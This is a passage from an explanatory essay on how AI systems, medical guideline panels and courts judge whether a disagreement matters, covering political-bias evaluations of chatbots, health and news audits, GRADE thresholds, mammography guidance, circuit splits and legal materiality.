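In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these conditions into contracts. Vendors have to supply documentation about their models and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. A vendor that fails to comply can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

The first condition covers certainty, and the second is meant to prevent favouritism among views. Neither requires a model to say how much a disagreement matters. The second might discourage it, because whether election fraud or police violence is a major issue is itself a partisan question in the United States. The exception for disclosed judgments could allow a model to grade disagreements by importance if the company published the standard it used.

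### How developers test for fairness

Developers also test whether their models are fair, and they are likely to improve whatever the tests measure. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. For example, testers might ask it to argue that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and, in a separate conversation, that the Republican approach is. The test uses 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence.

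Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three measures. *Even-handedness* is whether the tested model helps equally with both requests. A pair fails if, for example, one side gets three developed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats, qualifications or counterarguments. *Refusals* is how often the tested model declines to help.

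In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The models differed much more in how often they acknowledged opposing perspectives. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent of requests, Opus 4.1 refused 5 and Llama 4 refused 9. All five companies have since released newer models.

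Using its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade competitors could raise suspicions of bias, so Anthropic repeated the grading with Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 per cent of individual pairs, which was higher than the 85 per cent agreement between human raters. Overall scores from the two Claude graders correlated at more than 0.99, while those from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86. That is still high, but only three points separate the top four models, so their order could easily depend on the grader. The choice of grader is much less likely to explain the gap between those four and Llama 4.

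*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of how models respond to slanted questions. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another where both are legitimate, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worst on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in actual use showed any sign of political bias.

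In both of these tests, a model does the judging. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge instead. The participants compared 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. They perceived less slant when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral.

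In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes defining neutrality by people's approval. He points out that accuracy is not enough, because it is easy to deceive people using only true facts. His standard, maximum equal approval, requires that the same percentage of people on each side agree that an answer to a controversial question fairly includes their perspective, and that this percentage be as high as possible. By this standard, an answer that 80 per cent of each side consider fair is neutral, but one that 95 per cent of one side and 60 per cent of the other consider fair is not.

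### What the tests reward

All these tests measure fairness between sides, and none scores whether an answer conveys how much the disagreement matters. A model could get full marks on Anthropic's test by writing two equally good essays about a trivial dispute without mentioning that it was trivial. The measure of opposing perspectives does reward caveats. But an essay in favour of a carbon tax might concede that the paperwork would be tedious, or that the tax would fall hardest on poor households, and the measure does not assess which concession matters more to the case for the tax.

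That is partly because Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to find out whether their models favour a political side, and a test can show that well without measuring anything else. But a high score is not evidence that a model describes disagreements well. Equal treatment is also the wrong goal on some questions, because it creates false balance.

Stray's proposal could allow statements about how much a disagreement matters, at least when both sides agree on them. Although Gould and Dawkins disagreed about punctuated equilibrium, both would have approved of an answer saying that it cast no doubt on evolution. Creationists would not have approved. Whether the statement counts as neutral therefore depends on who belongs to the debate, and an evaluator has to decide that before counting approvals. Restricting the debate to biologists seems reasonable for a question about the pace of evolution, but a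 similar restriction is harder to find for most political questions.

### What chatbots actually did

Audits of chatbots' answers have produced less favourable results than the developers' tests, although the two measure different things. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 124 of the 250 answers (49.6 per cent) problematic, 49 of them highly so. An answer was problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional advice might plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The researchers paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

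The headline figure comes from tests run in February 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind the chatbots. The researchers wrote questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users would have received bad answers. It also combines false balance with other faults, so we cannot tell from it how common false balance was.

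Unlike the political tests, the audit takes account of the stakes, because the researchers defined a problem in terms of possible harm. A chatbot that treats an unproven cancer clinic as a reasonable alternative to chemotherapy has made a worse mistake than one that is too generous to a brand of sports drink. But the ratings apply to the chatbot's answer as a whole and do not record whether it told the user which of the disagreements it described were worth worrying about.

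In a larger audit for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages and assessed about 3,000 answers. About 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. The journalists also judged whether each answer gave enough context. They could mark an answer down for failing to explain that a dispute was peripheral, but also for a missing date or an unexplained name. These models also date from 2025.

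In a July 2026 study, researchers used a scale from 0 to 3 to score three models' responses to climate scepticism, and the scores hardly changed. Taken at face value, this suggests that the models are steady, which would reassure anyone worried that chatbots tell sceptics what they want to hear.

However, a four-point scale is too coarse to support much confidence in that conclusion. Suppose a model tells one user that people are causing global warming, then mentions that scientists are still working out the exact climate sensitivity. With a more sceptical user, it starts by describing the scientific debate over climate sensitivity at length, and mentions at the end that people are causing the warming. Both answers accept the scientific consensus, so the scale could easily give them the same score. But the second user might well think that the main question was still open.

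## How does medicine mark which disagreements matter?

Doctors often have to treat patients while researchers still disagree about the treatment, so medicine has had to work out which disagreements should change what a doctor does. Panels that write clinical guidelines grade the importance of outcomes and the strength of their own recommendations, and they have a test for whether a conflict between studies matters. Radiologists use a separate scheme to grade their disagreements with one another.

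### Rating the outcomes

Most guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for turning the results of studies into advice. A panel first lists the outcomes that a treatment might affect and scores each one from 1 to 9. Outcomes scoring 7 to 9 are critical to the decision, those scoring 4 to 6 are important but not critical, and those scoring 1 to 3 are of low importance. The panel grades the certainty of the evidence separately, on a four-step scale from high to very low.

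The panel for *European Guideline on Pre‐Operative Prevention of Surgical Site Infections Following Digestive Surgery* (Sayers, 2025), which included surgeons, nurses and patients, rated six outcomes critical: the overall rate of surgical site infection, the separate rates of superficial, deep and organ-level infections, death, and quality of life. None of the studies had measured quality of life, so the panel could not use it when writing its recommendations. An outcome can be critical even when there is no evidence about it, which is a good reason to rate importance and certainty separately.

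The scale is coarse, however. The panel put superficial wound infections in the top category along with death, though hardly anyone thinks the two are equally bad. A second survey separated them by asking members for the *minimal important difference*, which Sayers defines as the smallest difference in an outcome that would lead a panel member to choose one treatment over another. The median answer was 25 patients per 1,000 for superficial infections, 10 for deep ones and 5 for deaths. In one comparison of two antiseptics, the first led to 11 more infections per 1,000 patients overall, which was below the threshold of 25. But it also led to 18 more organ-level infections, which the panel considered significant because its threshold for those was 10.

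These ratings apply to outcomes. The Italian National Institute of Health came closer to rating disputes when it prepared two guidelines on autism. As Morgano, Fulceri and colleagues (2020) explain in *Introduction and methods of the evidence-based guidelines for the diagnosis and management*, the panels had 79 candidate questions about children and adolescents and 31 about adults, and each guideline could cover 16. Members scored every question from 1 to 9. They were asked to consider how often it came up, whether doctors were uncertain about it or varied in how they treated patients, and whether the answer would affect costs. They also considered whether there was new evidence and whether earlier guidelines had dealt with the question. The scores therefore show which questions most needed to be covered in a new guideline, and a very important question could score low because an earlier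 guideline had already answered it well.

### Strong and conditional recommendations

A GRADE panel makes a *strong* recommendation when a treatment's benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks, and a *conditional* one (formerly called weak) when the balance is less clear (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). *Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines* (Schünemann, Hill and colleagues, 2007) defines the two more practically, by how many well-informed people would want to follow the recommendation. Nearly all would want to follow a strong one, while most would want to follow a weak one but an appreciable number would not.

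The label partly indicates practical importance, since a patient's own preferences probably won't change what she should do if a recommendation is strong, but might if it is conditional. But a panel can make a conditional recommendation either because it doesn't know how well a treatment works, or because it does know and expects people to weigh the effects differently. Guyatt advises panels to generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, so the label also partly reflects certainty. A patient who sees only the word "conditional" can't tell whether she needs better evidence or a clearer idea of what she wants.

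Panels sometimes make strong recommendations on poor evidence. In 2006 the World Health Organization convened a panel on drugs for H5N1 bird flu. Its members had small case series, laboratory research and trials in people with ordinary seasonal flu, and they rated the evidence behind all 27 of their recommendations as very low quality. They still made 15 of the recommendations strong, including 11 against using a particular treatment.

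One of the strong recommendations was to treat H5N1 patients with the antiviral oseltamivir. Some members doubted that anyone could know whether it did more good than harm, so the panel voted. One member abstained and one wanted a weak recommendation. The strong recommendation prevailed because the disease could kill, there was no alternative treatment, and the drug was fairly cheap and seemed to have few serious side effects. It was still very uncertain whether the drug did more good than harm, but most of the panel thought doctors should give it without waiting for the answer.

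### Which side of the threshold?

When studies conflict, GRADE panels may lower their certainty in the evidence. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) is most concerned with conflicts in which what doctors should do depends on which result is true. It tells panels to first check whether the studies' estimates differ substantially and their confidence intervals (the ranges in which the true effects plausibly lie) barely overlap. If so, the panel compares the estimates with a threshold, either no effect or the minimal important difference. If most estimates are on the same side, the panel doesn't lower its certainty. If a substantial share lie on each side, it looks for an explanation, such as a drug working better in older people, and lowers its certainty if it can't find a credible one.

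The same reasoning applies to disagreements between experts. Suppose one camp thinks a drug helps 20 patients in every 1,000, and another thinks it helps 40. If the drug is worth its side effects and cost whenever it helps more than 10, both camps should prescribe it, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it has to help more than 30, whether anyone should take it depends on which camp is right.

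Whether the disagreement matters can also depend on the patient. Suppose the drug prevents strokes, and 200 in 1,000 untreated patients would have one. The first camp then thinks the drug cuts the risk by 10 per cent, preventing 20 strokes, and the second thinks it cuts the risk by 20 per cent, preventing 40. Guyatt and colleagues point out that a treatment usually reduces risk by about the same proportion in groups with very different starting risks. Among healthier patients, of whom only 60 in 1,000 would have a stroke, the camps would expect the drug to prevent 6 strokes or 12. With a threshold of 10 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients, the dispute doesn't affect whether the sicker patients should be treated, but it determines whether the healthier ones should be.

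Guyatt and colleagues give a real example from 13 trials of local anaesthetic injected around the knee after a knee replacement. The average reduction in pain ranged from zero to 36 millimetres across the trials, on a 100-millimetre scale, and chance could explain only about 5 per cent of the variation. Twelve of the 13 trials favoured the injections, so the variation hardly matters if the question is whether they relieve pain at all. It matters a lot if the question is whether they relieve pain by at least 10 millimetres, because eight trials reached that figure and five did not. *Misusing I² for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* describes two other bodies of evidence with high statistical variation in which every estimate fell on the same side of the threshold, so there was no reason to lower the certainty of the evidence.

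Guyatt and colleagues warn that panels will seldom need this test to excuse a conflict when estimates are far apart and their intervals do not overlap. The test can show that a particular disagreement is harmless, but it doesn't justify assuming that most disagreements are.

GRADE also makes a panel's certainty depend on how large a benefit it considers important. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which corticosteroids prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. A panel that considers 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 important can keep its certainty that the benefit is important, because the whole interval is above 5. A panel that sets the threshold at 10 has to lower its certainty, even though the trials are the same, because the interval extends below 10.

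Much therefore depends on who chooses the threshold. In *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, Huo, Yu and colleagues (2026) plan to ask a panel of seven doctors and two patient partners how many deaths per 1,000 would be important to patients if death were the only outcome. Members can choose 5, 10, 50 or 100, or write in another number. The panel will use the median. This method is at least explicit, but anyone who thinks one death in 1,000 is important has to write that in, and people tend to be influenced by the options they are shown. A different panel or list of options could change whether a disagreement counts as important.

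### When radiologists disagree

Two radiologists sometimes look at the same scan and report different things. In RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also scores a colleague's report on an earlier one. Under the current scale, adopted in 2016, a 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report. A 2 means the colleague made an understandable mistake, and a 3 means the colleague got something wrong that a radiologist should get right most of the time. The reviewer adds an "a" to a 2 or 3 if the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant, and a "b" if it is likely to be. Missing a faint tumour that most radiologists would also have missed might score 2b, and missing an obvious but harmless cyst might score 3a.

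The letters are useful because a glaring mistake is not necessarily an important one. An older version of the scale had four levels of agreement, and researchers commonly counted levels 3 and 4 as clinically significant, although those levels described how obvious the mistake was. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, used this method on 1,705 reports from a Canadian practice and found 10 clinically significant discrepancies, or 0.6 per cent, within the range of 0.2 to 3.0 per cent found in earlier studies. The missed findings they list include signs of poor blood supply to the heart, but also a stable, calcified lesion on a shoulder blade, which probably mattered much less.

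Rates like these depend partly on the reviewers. At one institution that O'Keeffe and colleagues mention, the share of reports given a 2 ranged from zero to 7.3 per cent for individual radiologists. Another study found that some reviewers marked full agreement with a report but criticised it in their written comments.

Anyone who wants to use such scores, for instance as labels for training an AI system, would want to know whether radiologists agree about which discrepancies are important. *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* (Tagliafico, Belgioia and colleagues, 2020) found fairly good agreement using a similar scale. Two bone specialists reread the scans of 70 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that damages bone. After conferring, they agreed that 46 of the original reports had no discrepancy, 10 had an unimportant one, and 14 had one that could affect the patient's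 care. Beforehand, their agreement was 0.67 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement on RADPEER itself has been much lower. In *Interrater Agreement in the Evaluation of Discrepant Imaging Findings With the Radpeer System* (2012), Bender, Linnau and colleagues had 21 radiologists score the same 25 cases on the older scale. Kappa was only 0.11, and still only 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scores to two categories, levels 3 and 4 versus the rest. The myeloma specialists had some advantages: there were only two of them, they worked in the same specialty, and they had a concrete example of an important discrepancy, a hole in the bone more than 5 millimetres wide. People may agree better about importance when someone has told them what would change a patient's treatment than when they have to decide that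 for themselves. Neither study shows that the discrepancies called important led to worse outcomes for patients.

### When should breast screening start?

Medical organisations have disagreed for years about when women should start having mammograms. In *When should you get a mammogram?*, Neergaard (2026) calls the decision confusing and notes that some groups recommend starting at 40 or 45 and another at 50. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose grades affect what American insurers cover, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. In April 2026 the American College of Physicians recommended one every two years from 50, and advised women in their forties to discuss the benefits and harms with a doctor (*New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo biennial mammography*, 2026). The American College of Radiology,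 in *Mammography Saves Lives*, recommends a mammogram every year from 40.

The Task Force and the physicians would probably still disagree if they accepted the same facts, which suggests that their dispute is about values rather than evidence. As NEJM Clinician reports in *New ACP breast cancer screening recommendations*, the physicians used the same systematic reviews as the Task Force, along with others from Canada and Europe. They concluded that false alarms, distress and unnecessary treatment might outweigh an uncertain benefit for women in their forties. *Screening for Breast Cancer*, a 2024 comparison of guidelines, likewise found that organisations on both sides relied on the same studies. *GRADE guidelines 15* explains that panels that value outcomes differently set different thresholds, and so can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

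Some of the dispute is still factual. The Task Force gave weight to rising rates of breast cancer in women under 50 and to new modelling, and the physicians were less convinced that earlier screening would help. In a joint statement quoted in The ASCO Post's *ACP issues controversial new breast cancer screening guidelines*, the radiologists and the Society of Breast Imaging accused the physicians of relying on "outdated and hyperbolic information" and warned of thousands of additional deaths.

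Researchers also disagree about overdiagnosis, which happens when screening finds a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimates that 1.25 women are overdiagnosed for every death from breast cancer that screening prevents. It cites an earlier European estimate of four overdiagnoses for every seven to nine deaths prevented, less than half that rate. The European estimate is for women screened from about 50 to 69, so it doesn't establish the rate for screening at 40.

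The threshold test helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. If everyone agreed that starting mammograms at 40 would save two lives per 1,000 women, a woman who would accept the false alarms to save one life per 1,000 should start at 40, and one who would accept them only to save five should wait. More research on mammograms would not settle their disagreement. But if plausible estimates ranged from zero to six lives per 1,000, better evidence could change both women's decisions.

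Neither woman can work out her threshold from GRADE's importance ratings. A Canadian panel described in *Screening for prostate cancer* rated deaths, false positives, overdiagnosis, incontinence and erectile dysfunction all critical, but those ratings don't show how many cases of one are worth accepting to avoid a case of another. Researchers can ask people how they weigh such outcomes, so the values in the dispute are partly a factual matter too. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* found that more than three-quarters of patients aged 50 to 69 may consider a reduction in breast cancer deaths worthwhile even if deaths overall do not fall. That evidence was of low certainty, however, and an individual woman may not share the majority's preference. The physicians therefore ask doctors to discuss each woman's values and preferences with her, in addition to whatever the law requires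 them to say about risks and alternatives.

The disagreement about starting age does not affect a 55-year-old woman at average risk, because all three American organisations recommend screening at her age, although they disagree about how often. The physicians' advice does not apply to a woman with a BRCA mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, because it covers only women at average risk. The disagreement about starting age matters most to an average-risk woman in her forties, and even the physicians leave the choice to her and her doctor.

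The labels in the European Commission's breast cancer screening guideline give readers some idea of how much a disagreement matters. According to *A Systematic Review of the Cost-Effectiveness of Screening Modalities for Breast Cancer*, the guideline strongly recommends screening from ages 50 to 69 and conditionally recommends it from 45 to 49. A reader can tell from the labels that the dispute about screening women in their late forties does not cast doubt on screening at 60.

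Governments face a different decision because they have to pay for the machines and staff. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* recommends screening women aged 45 to 49 only where a country has the capacity. The Canadian province of Manitoba will lower its screening age to 40 on 31 December 2026. Gerrard (2026), in *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40*, quotes Elizabeth Glaseman, who was diagnosed with breast cancer at 37. She welcomed the change but wondered whether the province had the machines, professionals and space for the scans.

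## How does the law decide which disagreements need settling?

A judge has to reach a verdict even when lawyers disagree about what the law means. Judges cannot settle every such disagreement, so they need ways to tell which ones matter. They may ask whether a disagreement would change the verdict, or whether it leaves people in different places living under different rules. When a company or a doctor has failed to tell someone something, judges ask whether a reasonable person would have wanted to know it.

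### Would the verdict change?

Law students in Germany learn to write a *Gutachten*, an opinion that works through a case one legal requirement at a time. Courts and scholars often disagree about what a requirement means. The student applies each view to the facts and argues for one only if the views lead to different results. Otherwise she notes that the result is the same and leaves the disagreement open.

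Alpmann Schmidt, a company that prepares German students for their law exams, gives the example of an employer who wants to hire only a Christian. A Muslim applicant tells him that she is Christian, and he hires her. When he discovers the lie, he tries to cancel the contract. The German Civil Code allows this if someone obtained his agreement by deceit or by an unlawful threat. Some lawyers argue that any deliberate deceit is enough, because the code applies the word "unlawful" only to threats. Others argue that the deceit must be unlawful too, and that people may lie in reply to a question the employer had no right to ask. The employer can cancel under the first view but not under the second, so the student must choose between them.

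Now suppose the job is driving a lorry, and the applicant lied about having a licence. The employer was entitled to ask, so the lie was unlawful and the employer can cancel the contract on either view. The lawyers disagree about the code as much as before, but nobody has to settle their disagreement to decide this case.

The test can also show which part of a dispute matters. A model answer from Goethe University Frankfurt deals with a case in which one of two acquaintances living in the same house kills the other. German law treats a treacherous killing as murder, and the courts generally call a killing treacherous if the killer deliberately exploits the victim's lack of suspicion. Some scholars want to narrow this definition. One proposal would exclude killings that are not especially reprehensible in light of all the circumstances, and another would require the killer to have betrayed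 a special relationship of trust. According to the model answer, the killing is not treacherous under either proposal, so the student has to decide whether to narrow the definition, but not which proposal is better.

This is similar to the thresholds used by medical guideline panels, where two estimates of a drug's benefit can differ without affecting whether anyone should take it. But the idea can only be applied to a particular case. Someone who asks an AI system whether an employer can cancel a contract because of a lie may not say what the lie was about. The system could still answer well by explaining that the two views differ only if the employer had no right to ask the question. The user could then work out whether the dispute affects her.

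A legal question that doesn't affect the outcome of one case may decide thousands of others. For example, a woman might claim a disability benefit under a rule that lawyers interpret in two ways. If she applied a month late, she loses on either interpretation, so the court doesn't need to choose between them. But everyone who applied on time still needs to know which interpretation is right.

A court could still settle a question that cannot affect the result, but in most courts only the rulings a judge needed to reach the result bind later judges. Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, examines an alternative under which courts can also make binding rulings on other points. This alternative develops the law faster and makes a court's stated rules more consistent, but it also tempts judges to overreach and gives more influence to judges with unusual opinions. Judges may also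 hear poor arguments about a question that cannot affect the result, because neither side has much reason to argue it well.

### When appeal courts disagree

The United States has 13 federal courts of appeals, 12 of which cover particular regions. If the Supreme Court has not settled a question, each can answer it independently, and its answer binds the federal trial courts in its region. When two courts of appeals answer the same question differently, lawyers call it a circuit split.

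The law professor Arthur Hellman mentions a simple example in *Light on a Darkling Plain* (1998). Courts disagreed about whether to value a dead person's mutual fund shares at the price the fund charged new investors or at the lower price at which it bought shares back. In 1973 the Supreme Court chose the lower price. Not much may have depended on which price it chose, since either would have given a workable rule, but the disagreement was worth ending because two families with identical shares should not owe different amounts of federal tax just for living in different states.

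The U.S. Supreme Court cannot take every split, or conflict between courts of appeals. In its 2024 term it received 3,856 cases and decided 68 after hearing argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The same report lists 97 splits that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still unresolved in July 2026. Under the Court's Rule 10 (*Part III. Jurisdiction on Writ of Certiorari*), the justices may take a case when courts of appeals have reached conflicting decisions "on the same important matter", so a split is not enough by itself. But the rule does not define "important", and the reasons it lists do not bind the justices.

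In 1990 Congress asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, how many conflicts the Supreme Court was leaving unresolved and whether they were tolerable. The Center's *Structural and Other Alternatives for the Federal Courts of Appeals* (1993) describes Hellman's research on these questions. He first counted conflicts in cases the Court had refused to hear in its 1989 term. In a random sample of 252 petitions, one-fifth of the relevant group, he found 43 well-supported conflicts that he had not already identified from Justice Byron White's public objections to the refusals. He multiplied by five to estimate 215 for the term. An earlier committee had guessed 60 to 80 a year.

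Hellman then followed 142 conflicts the Court had declined to resolve in its 1984 and 1985 terms. Congress wanted to know whether conflicts led federal agencies to disregard court rulings, encouraged people to shop for a friendly court, imposed costs on organisations operating in several regions, or caused similar people to be treated unfairly. Hellman judged unfairness by reading later decisions to see whether the difference in law had produced different outcomes.

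The Supreme Court later settled 47 of the 142 conflicts, and some others ended when Congress changed the law or a court of appeals changed its position. A few stopped coming up. Only 62 continued to produce litigation, and for 25 of those Hellman found strong evidence that the conflict had not led to anyone being treated differently. Fewer than 40 were still unsettled, still litigated, and responsible for the outcome of at least one reported case. Hellman called these "a rather paltry harvest from two terms". The other conflicts, more than 70 per cent of the total, were tolerable by this standard.

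Calling all of these conflicts "tolerable" is too generous. The Supreme Court presumably thought that many of the 47 it later resolved were important, and people whose cases ended before then had to live with the inconsistency. Hellman's method could also miss people who changed their behaviour or accepted a poor settlement because of the law in their region, since they would not appear in a reported decision.

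Some conflicts between courts make one side's case easier to prove without clearly deciding who wins. For example, one court might presume that a claim is valid unless the defendant shows otherwise, while another makes the claimant prove it. Nobody may be able to identify a case that would have come out differently, but claimants would probably win more often in the first court. The Federal Judicial Center calls this systematic bias. A test that counted only disagreements that change the outcome of an identifiable case would wrongly exclude such conflicts.

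*Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (Beim and Rader, 2019) is less reassuring about splits that arose between 2005 and 2013. The Supreme Court resolved a third of them, within three years, and the rest kept producing litigation. Continuing litigation does not prove that a split does harm, as Hellman's 25 cases show. But the Court settled a third of Hellman's conflicts after first turning them all down, and it has much less room to do that today. It issued 151 full opinions in its 1987 term, more than twice as many as it does now.

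The justices' choices are not a reliable ranking of legal importance either. In *Which Splits?*, Narechania (2025) searched opinions from 1925 to 2021 for terms that appeared often and close to the justices' explanations of why they had taken a case. Disputes about the meaning of statutes dominated. Tax ranked above constitutional questions, although several justices have complained that tax cases are dull. The Court rarely explains why it refuses a case, so Narechania could not compare the splits it took with those it turned down.

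Narechania also reviews studies suggesting that the Court is more likely to step in when one side of a split is far from its own ideology. Beim and Rader found that the Court was about 31 per cent more likely to resolve splits about economic activity than splits about criminal procedure. That is weak evidence that economic splits are more important, since criminal procedure may matter more to someone in prison. The justices may also pass over an important dispute because the case is poorly suited to settling it, or because they want more courts to consider it first. *Twelve sisters*, a dissertation on 151 splits, found little evidence that courts learn much from the delay.

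### What would a reasonable investor want to know?

American securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about *material* facts. *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned a proposal to sell TSC's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34 per cent of TSC's shares. A shareholder complained that the document asking investors to approve the sale had left out facts about National's influence over TSC. A lower court ruled in the shareholder's favour, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a stricter test, requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important when deciding how to vote.

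The one-word change matters because almost anything might interest somebody. Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) explains that the Court worried too low a standard would make companies liable for insignificant omissions and lead managers to protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". An AI system that mentioned every dispute about a subject would bury its users in the same way.

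A missing fact is material if it would probably have had "actual significance" in a shareholder's deliberations, or would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to her. She does not have to prove that it would have changed her vote, so materiality is broader than the German test. For example, a shareholder who learns that the buyer has influence over her company's board might look harder at the price and still vote for the sale. The importance of a fact also depends on what she already knows. TSC had already told investors that National owned shares in it and had nominated half its directors, so further details about National's influence were not obviously important.

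Twelve years later, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when an event that may never happen is material. Combustion Engineering had been discussing a merger with Basic, a company that made heat-resistant materials. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then agreed to the merger. Investors who sold their shares after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price Combustion paid. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the merger and its significance to the company.

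Suppose a share trades at $20, and a merger would make it worth $40. If the talks have a one-in-ten chance of success, news of them is worth roughly $2 a share. If the merger would add only $1 to the price, the same news is worth ten cents. The Court wanted judges to balance probability against magnitude without following an exact formula, and it did not say how large the result had to be. The expected value of information is a more formal version of the same reasoning. Both versions are hard to use when an outcome is extremely unlikely but enormous, because a small error in the probability can make a trivial fact count as important.

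Under this test, weak evidence can also matter. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), some users of a drug manufacturer's main product, a cold remedy, had reported losing their sense of smell. The company argued that reports of side effects could not be material unless they revealed a statistically significant increase in risk. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* explains that the Court refused to adopt that cut-off. An investor would sensibly want to know about the reports before anyone had established the cause.

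### Who decides what matters to a patient?

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and they had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during delivery. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. The chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and the obstetrician thought that most women would ask for a caesarean if they knew about the risk, which she did not think was in their interest. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

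Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, British judges had long asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the test no longer applied to a doctor's duty to give advice, as Tan (2024) explains in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*. Doctors must now tell patients about material risks. According to *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024), a comment in the *Modern Law Review*, a court decides whether a risk is material by considering whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it. A risk is also material if the doctor should know that this particular patient would care about it.

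Doctors therefore cannot dismiss a risk just because they consider it small. The obstetrician said nothing because she expected most patients to change their plans if they heard about the risk, which was strong evidence that it was material. But courts hear these cases after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to exaggerate how much a reasonable person would have worried beforehand. The same risk can also matter more to some patients than to others. A one-in-a-hundred risk of a slight tremor may be unimportant to most people but decisive for a violinist, and her doctor may not know that she plays.

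Montgomery also gave patients the right to hear about reasonable alternative treatments, but left open who decides what is reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch went to hospital twice with chest pains and later died. His cardiologist had neither prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen nor discussed them with him, because she did not think them appropriate. His family argued that she should have mentioned them as an alternative. The Court unanimously decided that the Bolam test still determines which treatments are reasonable, provided the medical opinion supporting the doctor stands up to logical scrutiny.

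Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that a doctor cannot mention only the treatment she prefers. The Court imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, four of which the doctor considers reasonable, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. She must tell the patient about all four but need not mention the other six. The judges thought that a longer list could bombard patients with information, and that doctors should not have to offer treatments they believe to be wrong.

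Doctors therefore decide which options to offer, while the importance of a risk depends on what would matter to the patient. This division is often sensible, because cardiologists know more than their patients about which drugs might work but have no special knowledge of how much pain a patient would accept to avoid a risk. An AI system could similarly rely on experts to identify the defensible answers to a question, and on the user's circumstances to decide which differences between those answers to emphasise.

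The difficulty arises when doctors disagree about what is reasonable. Suppose half of all cardiologists would offer a drug and half would not, both for respectable reasons. A doctor who would not offer it need not mention it, so her patient may never learn of the disagreement, even if it is the one he would most want to know about. The Court had a reason to accept this, because a doctor who mentions a treatment as a reasonable option may then have to provide it. An AI system that describes the disagreement does not have to treat anyone, so it has much less reason to leave the drug out.

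## Can the importance of a disagreement be measured?

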